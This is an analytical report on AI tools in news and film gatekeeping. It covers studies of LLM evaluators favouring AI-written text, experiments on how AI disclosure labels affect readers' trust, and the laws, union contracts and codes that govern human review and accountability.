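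A writer who uses an LLM to polish a pitch may have an advantage if another LLM reads it. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) took 250 plot summaries of real films, had models write new summaries from each film's title and year, and asked models which film they would recommend based only on the summaries. The models chose the film with the GPT-4 summary 70% of the time. People who compared such pairs chose it 58% of the time, so in perhaps 12 of every 100 pairs, the film with the GPT-4 summary won only because a model was choosing. Models chose films with summaries by the older GPT-3.5 about as often as people did (56% and 57%).

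The human figure comes from only six research assistants. The comparison also favoured the AI summaries in one respect. The human summaries came from Wikipedia, whose contributors write to inform readers rather than to sell the film, so professional loglines might do better.

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) found that an LLM favoured AI-written stories more than people did. People and the LLM rated 100 human-written and 100 AI-written short stories on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who had written them. People rated the AI stories significantly higher on only two qualities, authenticity and elaboration. The LLM rated them higher on all 11, and gave every AI story full marks for creativity, originality and four other qualities.

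The gap in creativity scores was small, at 5.0 for AI stories and 4.9 for human ones. The bigger problem is that every AI story received full marks. A magazine that forwarded only stories with full marks for creativity would forward all the AI stories, good or bad, and reject some of the human ones.

Results change again when readers are told who wrote the text. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in 99 styles. They paired 30 of the retellings with GPT-4 versions and asked 556 people and 13 models which version better matched the intended style.

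| Labels on the two versions | People choosing the AI version | Models choosing the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. Without labels, the models had no preference for AI text, unlike the model in Tutone and colleagues' test. The two studies asked different questions, and Queneau is harder to outwrite than people answering writing prompts online. A preference for AI text therefore seems to depend on the task and the human writers in the comparison. The label effect is clearer. An AI reader could mark a script down merely because its use of AI is declared.

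Whether a model overrates AI writing also depends on whose judgments it is compared with. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), trained annotators found the human narrative more creative in 88 of 100 pairs, while Tutone and colleagues' raters saw little difference. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reviews such conflicting results and finds that lay readers often prefer AI stories while literary experts prefer human ones. Studios employ expert readers but sell tickets to the general public, so they would need to decide which group's preferences the tool should match.

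### What past hits teach a program

Forecasting programs can favour established names without anyone intending it. Suppose films by well-known directors open in 3,000 cinemas and films by newcomers in 1,000, and every cinema takes $20,000 whoever directed the film. The well-known directors' films take $60 million each and the newcomers' take $20 million. A program trained only on names and revenues will predict $40 million more for a well-known director, although the whole difference comes from the number of cinemas. If the studio uses the forecast to set budgets and releases, newcomers' next films will open in few cinemas again, and the new data will seem to confirm the forecast.

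Deleting directors' names would not fix this, because budgets and cast lists carry much of the same information. Lash and Zhao's program and Comcast's largest model both relied heavily on who was involved in a film. This may be legitimate in a revenue forecast, since stars sell tickets, but it is harder to defend in script coverage, which is supposed to assess the writing.

LLMs may also favour familiar forms because of how they rate surprise and creativity. In Tutone and colleagues' test, the model's surprise scores for human-written stories barely correlated with people's (a rank correlation of 0.01). People's creativity ratings correlated closely with novelty and surprise, while the model's correlated most closely with elaboration. If AI script readers rate scripts the same way, a detailed but predictable script could score higher than a strange and sparse one.

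Human gatekeeping in film also favours insiders, since a studio may reject a script without judging the writing if the writer has no agent, director or cast.

### Which remedies work

Hiding names works best when the bias comes from the name. In Khan and colleagues' test, hiding names removed the effect of the outlet's reputation, though some skew against right-leaning articles remained. Hoxha and Qirici cite an experiment in which replacing politicians' names with invented ones reduced bias when a model scored the tone of a text. But hiding names does not prevent bias triggered by dialect or non-native phrasing, and a model may still recognise a well-known script, as Quilty apparently did with *John Wick*.

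Telling a model to be fair is easy but unreliable. When Khan and colleagues instructed models not to favour any news source, the models' preferences barely changed and sometimes grew. More specific instructions can help. Lai told models to act as entertainment-news fact-checkers, which cut DeepSeek's false alarms by about half but had little effect on GPT-5.2's.

Kondapally and colleagues retrained a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard English one. This narrowed the gap for several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it compared them side by side. Scoring scripts separately before ranking them might therefore be safer than asking a model to choose between two. A company that does use pairs should run each pair in both orders, because GPT-4 picked whichever film came first 73% of the time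 in Laurito and colleagues' test.

Using several models helps only if their biases differ. Khan and colleagues found that models with strong preferences between outlets mostly preferred the same ones, so a vote among three of them would add little.

Reserving places for new writers would counter the bias whatever its cause, though none of these experiments tested this. Suppose an executive reads the 40 highest-scoring scripts and only six are by new writers. Reserving ten of the 40 places would bring in the next four new writers and push out the four lowest-scoring established ones. If scores near the cutoff differ by only a point or two, which is less than a script's score might change if it were uploaded again, the company would lose very little by the swap.

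### Is software fairer?

*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* makes a serious case that AI could reduce bias in how journal editors select papers. Editors receive more submissions than they can read closely, and their quick first judgements may favour men and well-known names. An AI assessment of each submission's content could give them a better basis for those judgements. However, this argument rests on a theoretical model, and the AI models in the paper's own experiment favoured prestigious authors when given their names.

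The harm from a bias also depends on how many companies share it. Suppose a writer sends a script to ten companies, and each company's reader has an 80% chance of rejecting it. If the readers decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 89%. If all ten companies rely on one tool that rejects the same share of scripts, the chance is 20%. Real readers share some tastes, so their figure would be lower than 89%.

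It is still unclear how biased the commercial script-reading tools are. These audits did not test ScriptSense, Callaia or Quilty. They tested general-purpose models with the researchers' own prompts, mostly on short texts. The vendors' instructions could reduce a model's bias or add to it. The closest evidence from a working newsroom is the small field test by Hagar and colleagues, which found a bias between kinds of story, not between writers or outlets.

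A buyer could test software for bias more easily than human readers, because an analyst would recognise a script on the second reading and the software may not. If the score gap between two versions of a script typically varies by about four points from script to script, detecting an average gap of two points would take roughly 35 scripts, or 70 uploads. That would cost about $5,500 at Callaia's price of $79 per upload, while Quilty's scores are free.

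## Telling audiences about AI: surveys and labelling experiments

A publisher can tell its audience that AI wrote a story, that AI chose or ranked it, or that a person reviewed it. Any of these can be true without the others. At iTromsø, for example, reporters write stories about documents that software picked out. Most research on disclosure is about AI writing, so it only partly helps a newsroom that uses AI mainly to find and rank stories.

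### How often newspapers disclose AI writing

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. They ran each article through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged 9.1% of the articles, 5.2% as AI-generated and the rest as a mixture of human and AI writing. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram.

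False alarms seem to be rare. In a test on 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when hardly anyone was writing with LLMs, Pangram flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, about 170 of the 17,059 flagged news articles would be false alarms.

Another detector, GPTZero, disagreed with Pangram on 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and on 10 of 500 that Pangram had labelled human-written. At those rates, GPTZero would also flag about 9% of the whole collection, but a fifth of the articles it flagged would be ones that Pangram had labelled human-written. The overall estimate is therefore more reliable than the verdict on any one article.

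The researchers then checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for notices about AI, and found them in only seven (3.5%). Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 2% and 7%. Only 14 of the 200 newspapers had a public policy on AI. Two of those policies banned AI-generated content, so the flagged articles in those newspapers were either breaches or false alarms.

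The sample has only one article per newspaper, so it may understate how many flagged articles carry a notice. Advance Publications, which owns several large news sites, uses AI for most of its weather reports and discloses this, but each of its newspapers could appear in the sample only once. The detector also can't show what AI did in a mixed article, and some newsrooms may see no need to disclose light editing.

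This method can't measure how often newsrooms disclose AI selection. A story reads the same whether an editor or a program chose it, so researchers would need to examine the newsroom's software or ask its staff.

### What a label does to trust

Toff and Simon, in *Or they could just not use it?*, tested how labels affect trust with 1,483 people in the US. Each person read one of three AI-generated articles, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. The articles were attributed to an invented publisher, Intelligent Press. The researchers randomly varied whether the article had a label disclosing the use of AI and whether it ended with a list of sources.

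People rated the publisher's trustworthiness at 5.9 out of 10 without the label and 5.5 with it. The difference is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen reader from the unlabelled group would give a higher rating than one from the labelled group about 55% of the time. The label had no measurable effect on how accurate or fair people found the article.

Yet 81% of people who had seen no label, and 84% of those who had, said that news organisations should tell their audiences when they use AI. Toff and Simon call this combination the dilemma of AI disclosure. A publisher loses some of its readers' trust if it discloses its use of AI as they ask, but it can avoid that loss by keeping quiet, unless someone finds out. Vague rules make it easier to keep quiet. In a study that Toff and Simon cite, 90% of 52 news organisations with published AI guidelines required some disclosure,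 but 82% did not specify how or when.

The lost trust is a problem for publishers, but readers may be right to be more cautious. All the articles in the experiment were AI-generated, so people who saw no label were trusting a publisher without knowing it used AI. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles flagged as AI-generated and 100 flagged as human-written, and found false or unsupported claims in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. AI may not explain the whole gap, because small newspapers use it more and may also have fewer editors. Still, a gap that large would justify somewhat lower trust in a publisher that uses AI to write articles.

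The label lowered trust most among people who already trusted the news and among those who knew more about how journalists work. It made no difference to people who distrust journalists, although Toff and Simon had expected them to prefer AI. If the same happens with real newspapers, labels will reduce trust somewhat among publishers' most loyal readers without increasing it among sceptics.

Listing the sources removed most of the label's effect. This is easy to do for articles that AI compiles from published reports, like the ones tested, but would be harder for stories based on interviews, especially confidential ones.

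### Short labels and detailed ones

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested whether more detail in AI labels helps in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*. They recruited 40 people from around a research campus to read short news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. Everyone first read four articles without a label. One group then read eight with a one-line label, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group's labels also described what AI had done, mentioned human review and included an address for reporting errors.

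After each article, participants could spend a token to see its source. After every four articles, they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

| | No label | One-line label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the article, from 3 to 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Articles whose source participants checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Decisions to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

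Prajod and colleagues conclude that detailed labels reduce trust and short ones do not. They may be right, but the evidence is weak because they analysed only 34 people. Judging by the percentages, 16 saw short labels and 18 saw detailed ones. The strongest result on subscriptions is that only four of those 18 would subscribe after reading largely AI-written articles with detailed labels. Three more subscribers would have raised the share from 22% to 39%. Everyone also read the unlabelled articles first, so some of the later decline could be due to tiredness or to participants guessing the study's purpose.

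Detailed labels lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones, which was unexpected because some earlier studies had found more resistance to AI in political news. Toff and Simon found little difference between topics, but their experiment was too small to rule one out.

The increase in source-checking is not clear evidence of distrust either. In interviews, 22 participants said they had checked a source because the topic interested them, and 19 mentioned trust. A label may be useful if it leads interested readers to look at the evidence.

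When the researchers showed participants both kinds of label, 22 preferred the detailed one and 11 the short one, even though detailed labels seemed to put readers off subscribing. Eight of the 11 who preferred short labels suggested one that readers could open for more detail. This seems a sensible compromise, but the experiment didn't test it.

Many readers may not notice labels. The researchers excluded six of the 40 participants because they had missed or not read the label in at least one session, despite instructions to read it. On a real news site, where readers get no such instructions, labels probably have less effect on trust in either direction. In Simon (2026), *AI is becoming an information gateway*, an average of 24% of people across nine countries remembered seeing an AI label on news in the previous week.

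*Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) uses the same experiment to argue that both formats fail readers. A short label can prompt readers to look for signs of AI without explaining what the AI did. Readers can scroll past a long label, leaving only an illusion of transparency. Participants also suggested charts of how much AI contributed, notices covering a whole outlet, and "no AI" labels for human work.

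A "no AI" label would be hard to guarantee. Russell and colleagues describe an article that seemed human-written except for a quotation, which the person quoted had probably produced with AI. Publishers would also have to decide whether a story qualifies if a reporter wrote it but AI found the lead. Readers might reasonably disagree, so publishers would need to state on the label that it covers only the writing.

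### Telling readers that a person checked

Naming a human reviewer might reduce the loss of trust if readers assume that nobody supervises AI-written news. Prajod and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether or not the headlines were true and whether a person or AI had written them. The researchers who ran it thought people took the label to mean that no human was involved.

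The detailed labels in the 2026 experiment mentioned human review, but they also listed AI's tasks, the publisher's principles and an address for complaints, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of mentioning review. The labels referred only to "a human journalist" or "human editors", without a name. Some participants wanted the short labels to include an assurance of human review, so people may value it even if it doesn't make them more likely to subscribe.

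Surveys suggest that a general promise of human oversight has a limited effect on audiences' comfort with AI-made news. Across the nine countries in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), an average of 12% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, and 19% were comfortable if humans provided some oversight (cited in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*). People in every country preferred human involvement, but most were not comfortable with news made mainly by AI.

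One reason may be that people doubt the checking happens. In the institute's 2025 survey, 33% thought journalists always or often checked AI output before publishing it, according to MediaPost. The figure was 57% among people who strongly trusted news and 19% among those who distrusted it. A notice about human review might therefore reassure mainly people who already assume it happens. They may also need that reassurance most, since the AI label reduced trust in publishers most among readers who trusted the news.

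A better test would show all readers the same article and AI label, and add a line such as "Checked by Maria Olsen, health editor" for a random half. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Toff and Simon found, researchers would need about 435 readers per version. If the line restored only half of the lost trust, they would need about four times as many.

Even if naming a reviewer raised trust, readers would not necessarily be better informed. From the editors' names on *The Sacramento Bee*'s AI-produced stories, readers can learn whom to hold responsible, but not what share of errors those editors catch. A newsroom that measured this share could publish it too.

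### Comfort with AI that chooses stories

The 12% and 19% figures are about using AI to make news, and people may feel differently about AI that selects it. MediaPost calls using AI to write news the public's "red line" in the 2025 survey. According to *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries, the public was more comfortable with AI in background tasks. Ranking stories is a background task, but it affects what people learn far more than spell-checking does, so people who are comfortable with AI checking spelling may not be comfortable with it ranking stories.

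Toff and Simon review earlier research which found that a substantial share of the public would rather have algorithms than journalists choose news. One of those studies, from 2023, found that people were generally sceptical of both, and that those who were more trusting in general approved more of each. If many readers already doubt editors, a notice that software ranked a page might reduce trust in a publisher less than a notice that software wrote an article. It might even raise some readers' trust.

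The closest experimental evidence comes from the German home page study, in which labelling a story "Recommended for you" made no difference to clicks. The label suggested a personal service and did not mention AI, and people may click on a story without trusting whoever chose it. Still, the result suggests that readers don't automatically avoid a story because they think software picked it.

People who get news from chatbots also accept some selection by AI, because the chatbot selects which reports to use in its answer. Simon reports that 72% of these users trusted the answers. But only 9% of people in the six countries with earlier data used AI for news, and they had chosen to do so. Their trust is a poor guide to how a newspaper's other readers would react to learning that AI had ranked its home page.

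Readers probably want to be told when AI selects stories, as they do when it writes them, since most people say yes when a survey asks whether they want to be told something. Findings about how much disclosure reduces trust, and which format works best, can't be applied to selection in the same way. A label on an article can show readers that AI recommended it, but not which stories AI left out. A notice for the whole page would suit selection better, and could explain what the software is designed to maximise, which positions editors control and how to see the page without personalisation.

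### Films and AI-informed greenlights

These experiments used news articles, so they are a weak guide to how film audiences would react to learning that a studio had used AI to choose a script. News readers often have to take a publisher's word for the facts, whereas filmgoers can judge a film for themselves after seeing it. A notice about AI use could still affect whether they buy a ticket.

Haverals and Martin's experiment with literary styles is a little more relevant because it involved creative work. Correct labels made people less likely to choose the AI version. But those labels identified AI as the writer, and audiences might care much less about AI coverage of a script that a person wrote. Researchers could test this by showing people the same trailer with different accounts of how the studio chose the film, then asking whether they would pay to see it.

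Writers have more reason than audiences to want this kind of disclosure. A notice in a film's credits would tell the public that AI helped choose the script, but it wouldn't help the writers whose scripts the same tool had rejected. If a company told those writers that it had used AI and gave them the coverage, they could point out a misread plot and ask for a human reading.

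## Laws, contracts and codes on who decides and who answers

Publishers and studios work under statutes, union contracts and voluntary codes. A regulator can fine a publisher that breaks the EU's AI Act, and an arbitrator can rule against an employer that breaks a contract, but a voluntary code depends on goodwill. Most of these rules cover text that AI writes, and few cover the choice of stories or scripts, so a company could follow all of them and still let software decide what its editors and executives see.

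### Who must decide

EU law does not require a person to approve AI-written news, but human review can help exempt a publisher from disclosing the use of AI. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires publishers to disclose when AI has generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt only if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

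This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed other parts of the Act that summer. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that many duties for "high-risk" systems moved to 2 December 2027, and that makers of existing generative systems were given until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output. Neither change affects a publisher's duty to label text.

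The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply, though signing it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Signatories commit to having policies for human review or editorial control before publication (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Media companies can use their existing editorial procedures and professional standards to meet this commitment, so a newspaper that already edits its copy may have little to change.

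It is less clear how thorough the review has to be. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026) interprets the Commission's draft guidelines as requiring substantive editorial oversight with clear accountability, so having a person simply "check" the text would not be enough. The Commission published final guidelines on 20 July, and national authorities will use them as their main reference (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Courts could still interpret the Act differently.

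On its wording, Article 50(4) would apply to common uses of AI roughly as follows.

| Use of AI | Must the publisher label it? |
|---|---|
| AI shortens a story about a council budget, and a reporter and an editor check the result | No |
| An AI agent writes and publishes a story about a council vote without a check | Yes |
| A chatbot on a newspaper's site answers a question about an election | Probably, because nobody can review the answer before the reader sees it |
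| Software ranks human-written stories on a home page | No, because it generates no text |
| Software writes coverage of a screenplay for an executive | No, because the company does not publish it |

The exception depends on whether a review took place, regardless of how many errors the reviewers catch, which can be fewer than half. It may also encourage quick reviews. If labels reduce readers' trust in a publisher, the publisher has a reason to do only enough checking to qualify for the exception.

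State Senator Patricia Fahy and Assemblymember Nily Rozic introduced New York's proposed FAIR News Act in early 2026. It would require news organisations both to label content that generative AI had substantially created and to have an employee with editorial control review it before publication, whereas in the EU the review replaces the label. The bill would also require news organisations to tell their journalists how they use AI.

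If the bill does not pass before the legislature's two-year session closes at the end of 2026, it will have to be reintroduced. If enacted, it would probably face a First Amendment challenge. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that forced newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised, partly because it intruded on editors' choices. The bill's supporters could answer that a label is factual and leaves editors free to publish what they like, but that argument is weaker for the compulsory review.

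The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has guidelines on AI in journalism that cover selection as well as writing. Its media committee adopted them in late 2023. They treat choosing to use a tool as an editorial decision and include a checklist of questions for newsrooms to ask suppliers. They are not binding, so their value depends on newsrooms asking those questions before signing a contract.

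### What newsroom contracts require

Union contracts often impose stricter duties than the law does, and unions can enforce them through arbitration, as happened at Politico. Its contract requires 60 days' notice of AI that would materially affect journalists' work, and "human oversight" when AI assists with newsgathering. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken these terms with two products, one that published live AI summaries of political events in 2024 and one that generated reports for paying subscribers. The arbitrator counted capturing and summarising a live event as newsgathering. If other arbitrators agree, a publisher could not avoid an oversight clause merely by having its product team run the tool.

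*The Philadelphia Inquirer*'s new contract gives staff an earlier role. Union members approved it by 156 votes to four in October 2026, according to the newspaper's own report, *Philadelphia Inquirer employees secure new union contract with raises and AI protections* (Perez-Castells, 2026). Union employees must take part in creating or verifying any AI-generated content, and they can remove their bylines from it. The company must also include union members in developing, training and maintaining AI tools. A committee will meet monthly to discuss topics including "the implementation of AI-generated and AI-assisted editorial content".

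The clause on developing tools is the most relevant to gatekeeping, because it gives journalists a say in the instructions for Scrape, the tool that finds items for the newspaper's newsletters. The clause on verification works only if the newspaper knows that AI produced the content. The Inquirer did not know that AI had produced the summer reading list it printed in 2025, so the same clause might not have stopped its publication.

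Union members at *The Seattle Times* picketed on 30 September 2026 while still negotiating with the company. The company had agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories (Kaste, 2026, *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections*). The union also wanted a guarantee that AI would not replace any newsroom jobs, including those of copy editors and photographers. Without such a guarantee, a newspaper could keep its promise that people write every story but still remove the copy editors who check them.

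USA TODAY Co., which owns the *Akron Beacon Journal* and the *Record-Courier* in Ohio, added a chatbot called DeeperDive to their websites to summarise their coverage. The NewsGuild-CWA's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026) states that company standards require a "human in the loop" before computer-generated content is published, and that the chatbot breaks them. In protest, journalists at both newspapers announced that they would withhold their bylines for 14 days from 28 October, a period that included the November election.

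The union also reports that DeeperDive once replaced a murder suspect's name with that of the reporter covering the case. The union is a party to the dispute, but its basic objection is hard to answer. A chatbot writes its reply after a reader asks a question, so an editor can't approve the reply first. The company could have people test the chatbot in advance and review samples of its answers, but it would then need to change its standard to describe that weaker form of oversight.

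Employers have some good reasons to avoid detailed promises. Tools change much faster than contracts, and the Inquirer's contract lasts until 2029. A clause that suits today's chatbots could block a useful tool next year or fail to cover a harmful one. Hollywood studios made a similar argument in 2023, saying that it was too early to negotiate over AI and that they preferred to wait until 2026 (Fortune, 2023). Publishers may also object to an arbitrator judging whether software chose the right stories, since that judgment is normally an editor's.

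The argument that tools change quickly supports flexible terms more than it supports having no terms. A committee that meets monthly can discuss a new tool within weeks. But its listed task is to discuss AI, and a right to discuss a tool is much weaker than a right to stop its use.

### Who must be told that software chose the stories

EU duties to explain recommendations generally do not apply to a publisher's own home page. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out the main factors behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. Under the Act, a platform stores material its users provide and makes it public, whereas a newspaper's home page carries stories the publisher has chosen. A comment section does not normally make the site a platform, because the comments are a minor addition to the news.

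Somewhat oddly, a social network that recommends a newspaper's story must explain how its recommendations work, but the newspaper need not do so when it recommends the same story on its own home page, even if software personalises most of the page.

If the publisher personalises the page with information about individual readers, data protection law requires it to tell them that it uses their data and for what purpose. It might do so with a sentence about "personalised content" in a privacy policy, which is far less informative than an explanation of how the system weighs clicks against an editor's rating. A ranking system that uses no personal data would not require even this notice.

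EU media law also assumes that publishers are in charge of selection. The European Media Freedom Act defines editorial responsibility as effective control over the selection of content and its organisation. A publisher could argue that it exercises this control by choosing the ranking system and setting its goals. That argument seems fair when editors understand the goals and can change them, but less so when the publisher bought the system from a supplier that will not explain it.

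### The writers' agreements and AI that reads scripts

The studios' agreement with the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for US film and television writers, has detailed rules on using AI to write scripts but barely covers using it to read them. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces the relevant part, Article 72, which defines generative AI as technology that "learns patterns from data and produces content, including written material", and excludes "traditional AI" that performs "operational and analytical functions".

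A program that only forecasts revenue therefore seems to fall outside the definition. An AI script reader analyses a script but also writes a report, so the guild could reasonably call it generative. Even then, most of Article 72 would not affect it. The terms on pay, credit and rights stop a studio from giving a writer an AI-written screenplay and paying only for a rewrite, but they don't restrict what the studio may use to decide whether it wants a screenplay.

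The duty of disclosure is similarly limited, applying when a company gives a writer AI-written material and instructs the writer to use it as "the basis for writing literary material". AI coverage that only executives see does not meet that description, so the company can rely on it to reject a script without telling the writer.

The guild takes a broader view of notes. WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, lists "AI-generated notes" among the things employers must disclose. This reading is sensible if the writer has to base a new draft on the notes, but a company could argue that a rewrite is based on the earlier draft and that notes are only comments on it. An executive who explained the AI's notes in their own words would probably have nothing to disclose on either reading.

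Article 72 also bars companies from requiring writers to use AI that generates what would count as literary material if a person had written it. Companies may still require writers to use programs that generate no written material, such as plagiarism detectors. A studio could plausibly argue that this lets it require writers to run their drafts through a scoring tool. The argument is less clear for a tool that writes a full report, because the report is written material but is not a screenplay, treatment or anything similar.

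The guild can best learn about script-reading tools by meeting with the companies. Each company must meet the guild at least twice a year, if asked, to discuss its use of generative AI in "motion picture development and production", and development includes assessing scripts. Written By, the guild's magazine, reports that the guild has met every major studio and has seen no evidence that they use AI to generate written material or assign writers to work on AI-generated material. That finding does not cover whether they use AI to read scripts. The meetings can also be confidential, so a guild official might learn that a studio uses such a tool but be unable to tell the writers whose scripts it assessed.

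The 2026 agreement runs until May 2030 and changes little about this. It adds one duty, to notify the guild when a company licenses scripts for AI training (WGA, 2026). The duty applies only if the company licenses the scripts for payment to an unaffiliated company, and the AI system is commercially available to the public and intended for "creating new outputs". A studio that gave its scripts to a forecasting company to improve a private revenue-prediction tool would probably not have to notify the guild. The 2023 terms also did not stop studios from training AI on scripts they own, as Fortune notes.

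### Uploading scripts and recording pitches

Under the agreement, a writer working for a studio must get the studio's consent before using generative AI and must follow its policies, but the studio doesn't need the writer's consent to use AI on the same script. The studio normally owns the work it commissions, and Article 72 doesn't stop it from uploading a draft to an AI script reader.

An unsold script is different because the writer still owns the copyright. A producer who uploads it makes a copy, and whether that is lawful may depend on what the writer agreed to when submitting it. Writers could ask agents and producers to promise not to upload scripts without permission, or to use only tools whose terms forbid training on them. A well-known writer might get such a promise, but a newcomer who insists on one may lose the chance to have a script read, so a collective agreement would be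 a better way to secure it than individual bargaining.

Writers also take a risk when they upload their own scripts. The WGA warns that the terms of some public AI tools let the developer train models on whatever users enter, and it recommends checking an employer's policy before uploading. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the guild advises writers to refuse if a company asks to transcribe a pitch meeting with AI, on the grounds that a transcript amounts to written material the company has not paid for. A transcript would also let the company score a pitch that the writer meant only for people to hear.

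### The framework from the Kennedy talks

A separate attempt to agree on rules began in November 2023, when the producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, privately brought together film-makers, studio executives and technologists. In August 2026 a meeting of 120 people produced the group's first public document. Rushfield (2026), in *First Look*, describes its origins and acknowledges attending the talks.

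According to Magpie's summary, the document divides AI in film-making into categories. "Utility" tools do technical jobs such as removing noise from a picture. In "human generative workflows", artists use generative models but control the result in detail. "Machine-generative" material comes from prompts alone and replaces human work. The group considers the first two eligible for copyright, but probably not the last.

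These categories cover filmmaking but not the choice of which films to make. An AI script reader would count as a utility tool if the test is whether its output appears on screen. Unlike a tool that removes noise from a picture, though, it can end a project by rejecting a script. The group's main idea, that the industry should ask who controls the creative choices instead of whether anyone used AI, could still help. For greenlighting, that would mean asking whether an executive read the script before rejecting it. The document is a non-binding basis for discussion, but the seniority of the participants may give it some influence on future contracts.

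### Who is liable

Publishers remain responsible for what they publish, whether a person or software wrote it. If a newspaper's own chatbot named a reporter as a murder suspect, the reporter could sue the publisher for defamation, and blaming the software would be a poor defence. The outcome would depend on local law. In most US states, a private person would have to show that the publisher was at least negligent, and a failure to test the chatbot could be evidence of negligence. The publisher might then recover its losses from the chatbot's supplier if their contract allowed it.

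A publisher that breaks Article 50 can face a separate fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, as Faegre Drinker notes. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized ones. A publisher with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million, and a local newspaper with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. Regulators can set fines well below these limits.

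Newsrooms and studios face much less liability for what they leave out than for what they release. People usually can't sue a newspaper for ignoring a story or a studio for rejecting a script, unless the decision broke a contract or a law against discrimination. This protects editors' freedom to choose, and giving every rejected writer a claim would be a mistake. But the threat of a lawsuit therefore gives companies almost no reason to check what their AI tools filter out, although it does give them a reason to check what the tools produce.

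### When a casting suggestion becomes a hiring decision

In this field, employment law is most likely to apply to casting, because a production usually employs its actors. Largo.ai produces "match scores" for actors, and similar scores from an office recruitment tool would clearly raise questions under laws on automated hiring.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk. From December 2027, companies that use them will have to assign people to oversee them, keep logs and tell candidates about them. A supplier of casting forecasts could argue that its tool predicts a film's revenue and is not intended to select anyone. That argument is plausible if the tool estimates how much a famous lead would add to ticket sales, but weak if it ranks actors by their fit for a role. The Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence decisions,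 but not those that profile individuals, and scoring actors on their past work may well count as profiling.

California civil rights regulations in force since October 2025 apply anti-discrimination law to software that makes or facilitates hiring decisions, and require employers to keep related records for four years. The state's privacy rules, which take effect for existing uses in January 2027, also require notice and either a way to opt out or a human appeal, but only if software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. To count as involved in the decision, a person must understand the software's output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. An executive who looked only at the ten highest-scoring actors might not meet that test for the rest.

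New York City's law on automated hiring tools is narrower. It requires a yearly independent bias audit and advance notice, but it protects only people who have applied for a specific job. An actor who auditions could be covered, but an actor whose name the software never suggested probably isn't, because they haven't applied for anything.

Studios can also argue that the First Amendment protects casting as a form of expression. A federal court in Tennessee accepted this argument in 2012, when it dismissed a race discrimination case over the casting of *The Bachelor*. Another court might disagree, particularly if a studio had let software make the choice for commercial reasons and could not explain what the choice expressed.

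Script coverage is further from employment law, since buying a finished script is not hiring. But studios also read sample scripts when hiring for television writers' rooms. If a writer lost such a job because of AI coverage of a sample, the same laws could apply, even if the company used the same tool to assess scripts it might buy.

### Who can inspect the tools

Outsiders have almost no right to examine a newsroom's ranking system or a studio's script-reading system. Article 50 gives regulators a reason to ask whether a person reviewed an AI-written story, but not why the ranking system placed it last on the home page. The code of practice commits AI developers to giving authorities access to their systems for marking and detecting AI output, but that access would not help anyone examine a newsworthiness score.

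Unions have the best access at present. Inquirer staff will help maintain their newspaper's tools, so they should be able to see the instructions and try changing them. The Writers Guild can discuss a studio's use of generative AI, but Article 72 gives it no explicit right to test the software. Jackson Lewis (2026), a law firm that advises employers, expects AI governance to remain a central issue in future bargaining. The guild could usefully demand the right to run test scripts through a studio's tool, because it would learn much more from the results than from hearing the tool described in a meeting.

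### What each safeguard would catch

Reformers have proposed several safeguards to fill these gaps. Each deals with a different kind of failure.

| Safeguard | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Named decision-maker | Decisions for which nobody takes responsibility | Good work that the named person never saw |
| Log of overrides | Reviewers who accept every suggestion | Good work that the software filtered out |
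| Outside audit | The biases that the auditor tests for | A misreading of one particular script |
| Notice to writers | Factual errors in coverage, if writers receive it | Bias that shows up only across many scripts |
| Appeal to a human reader | Bad rejections that writers challenge | Bad rejections of writers who do not appeal |

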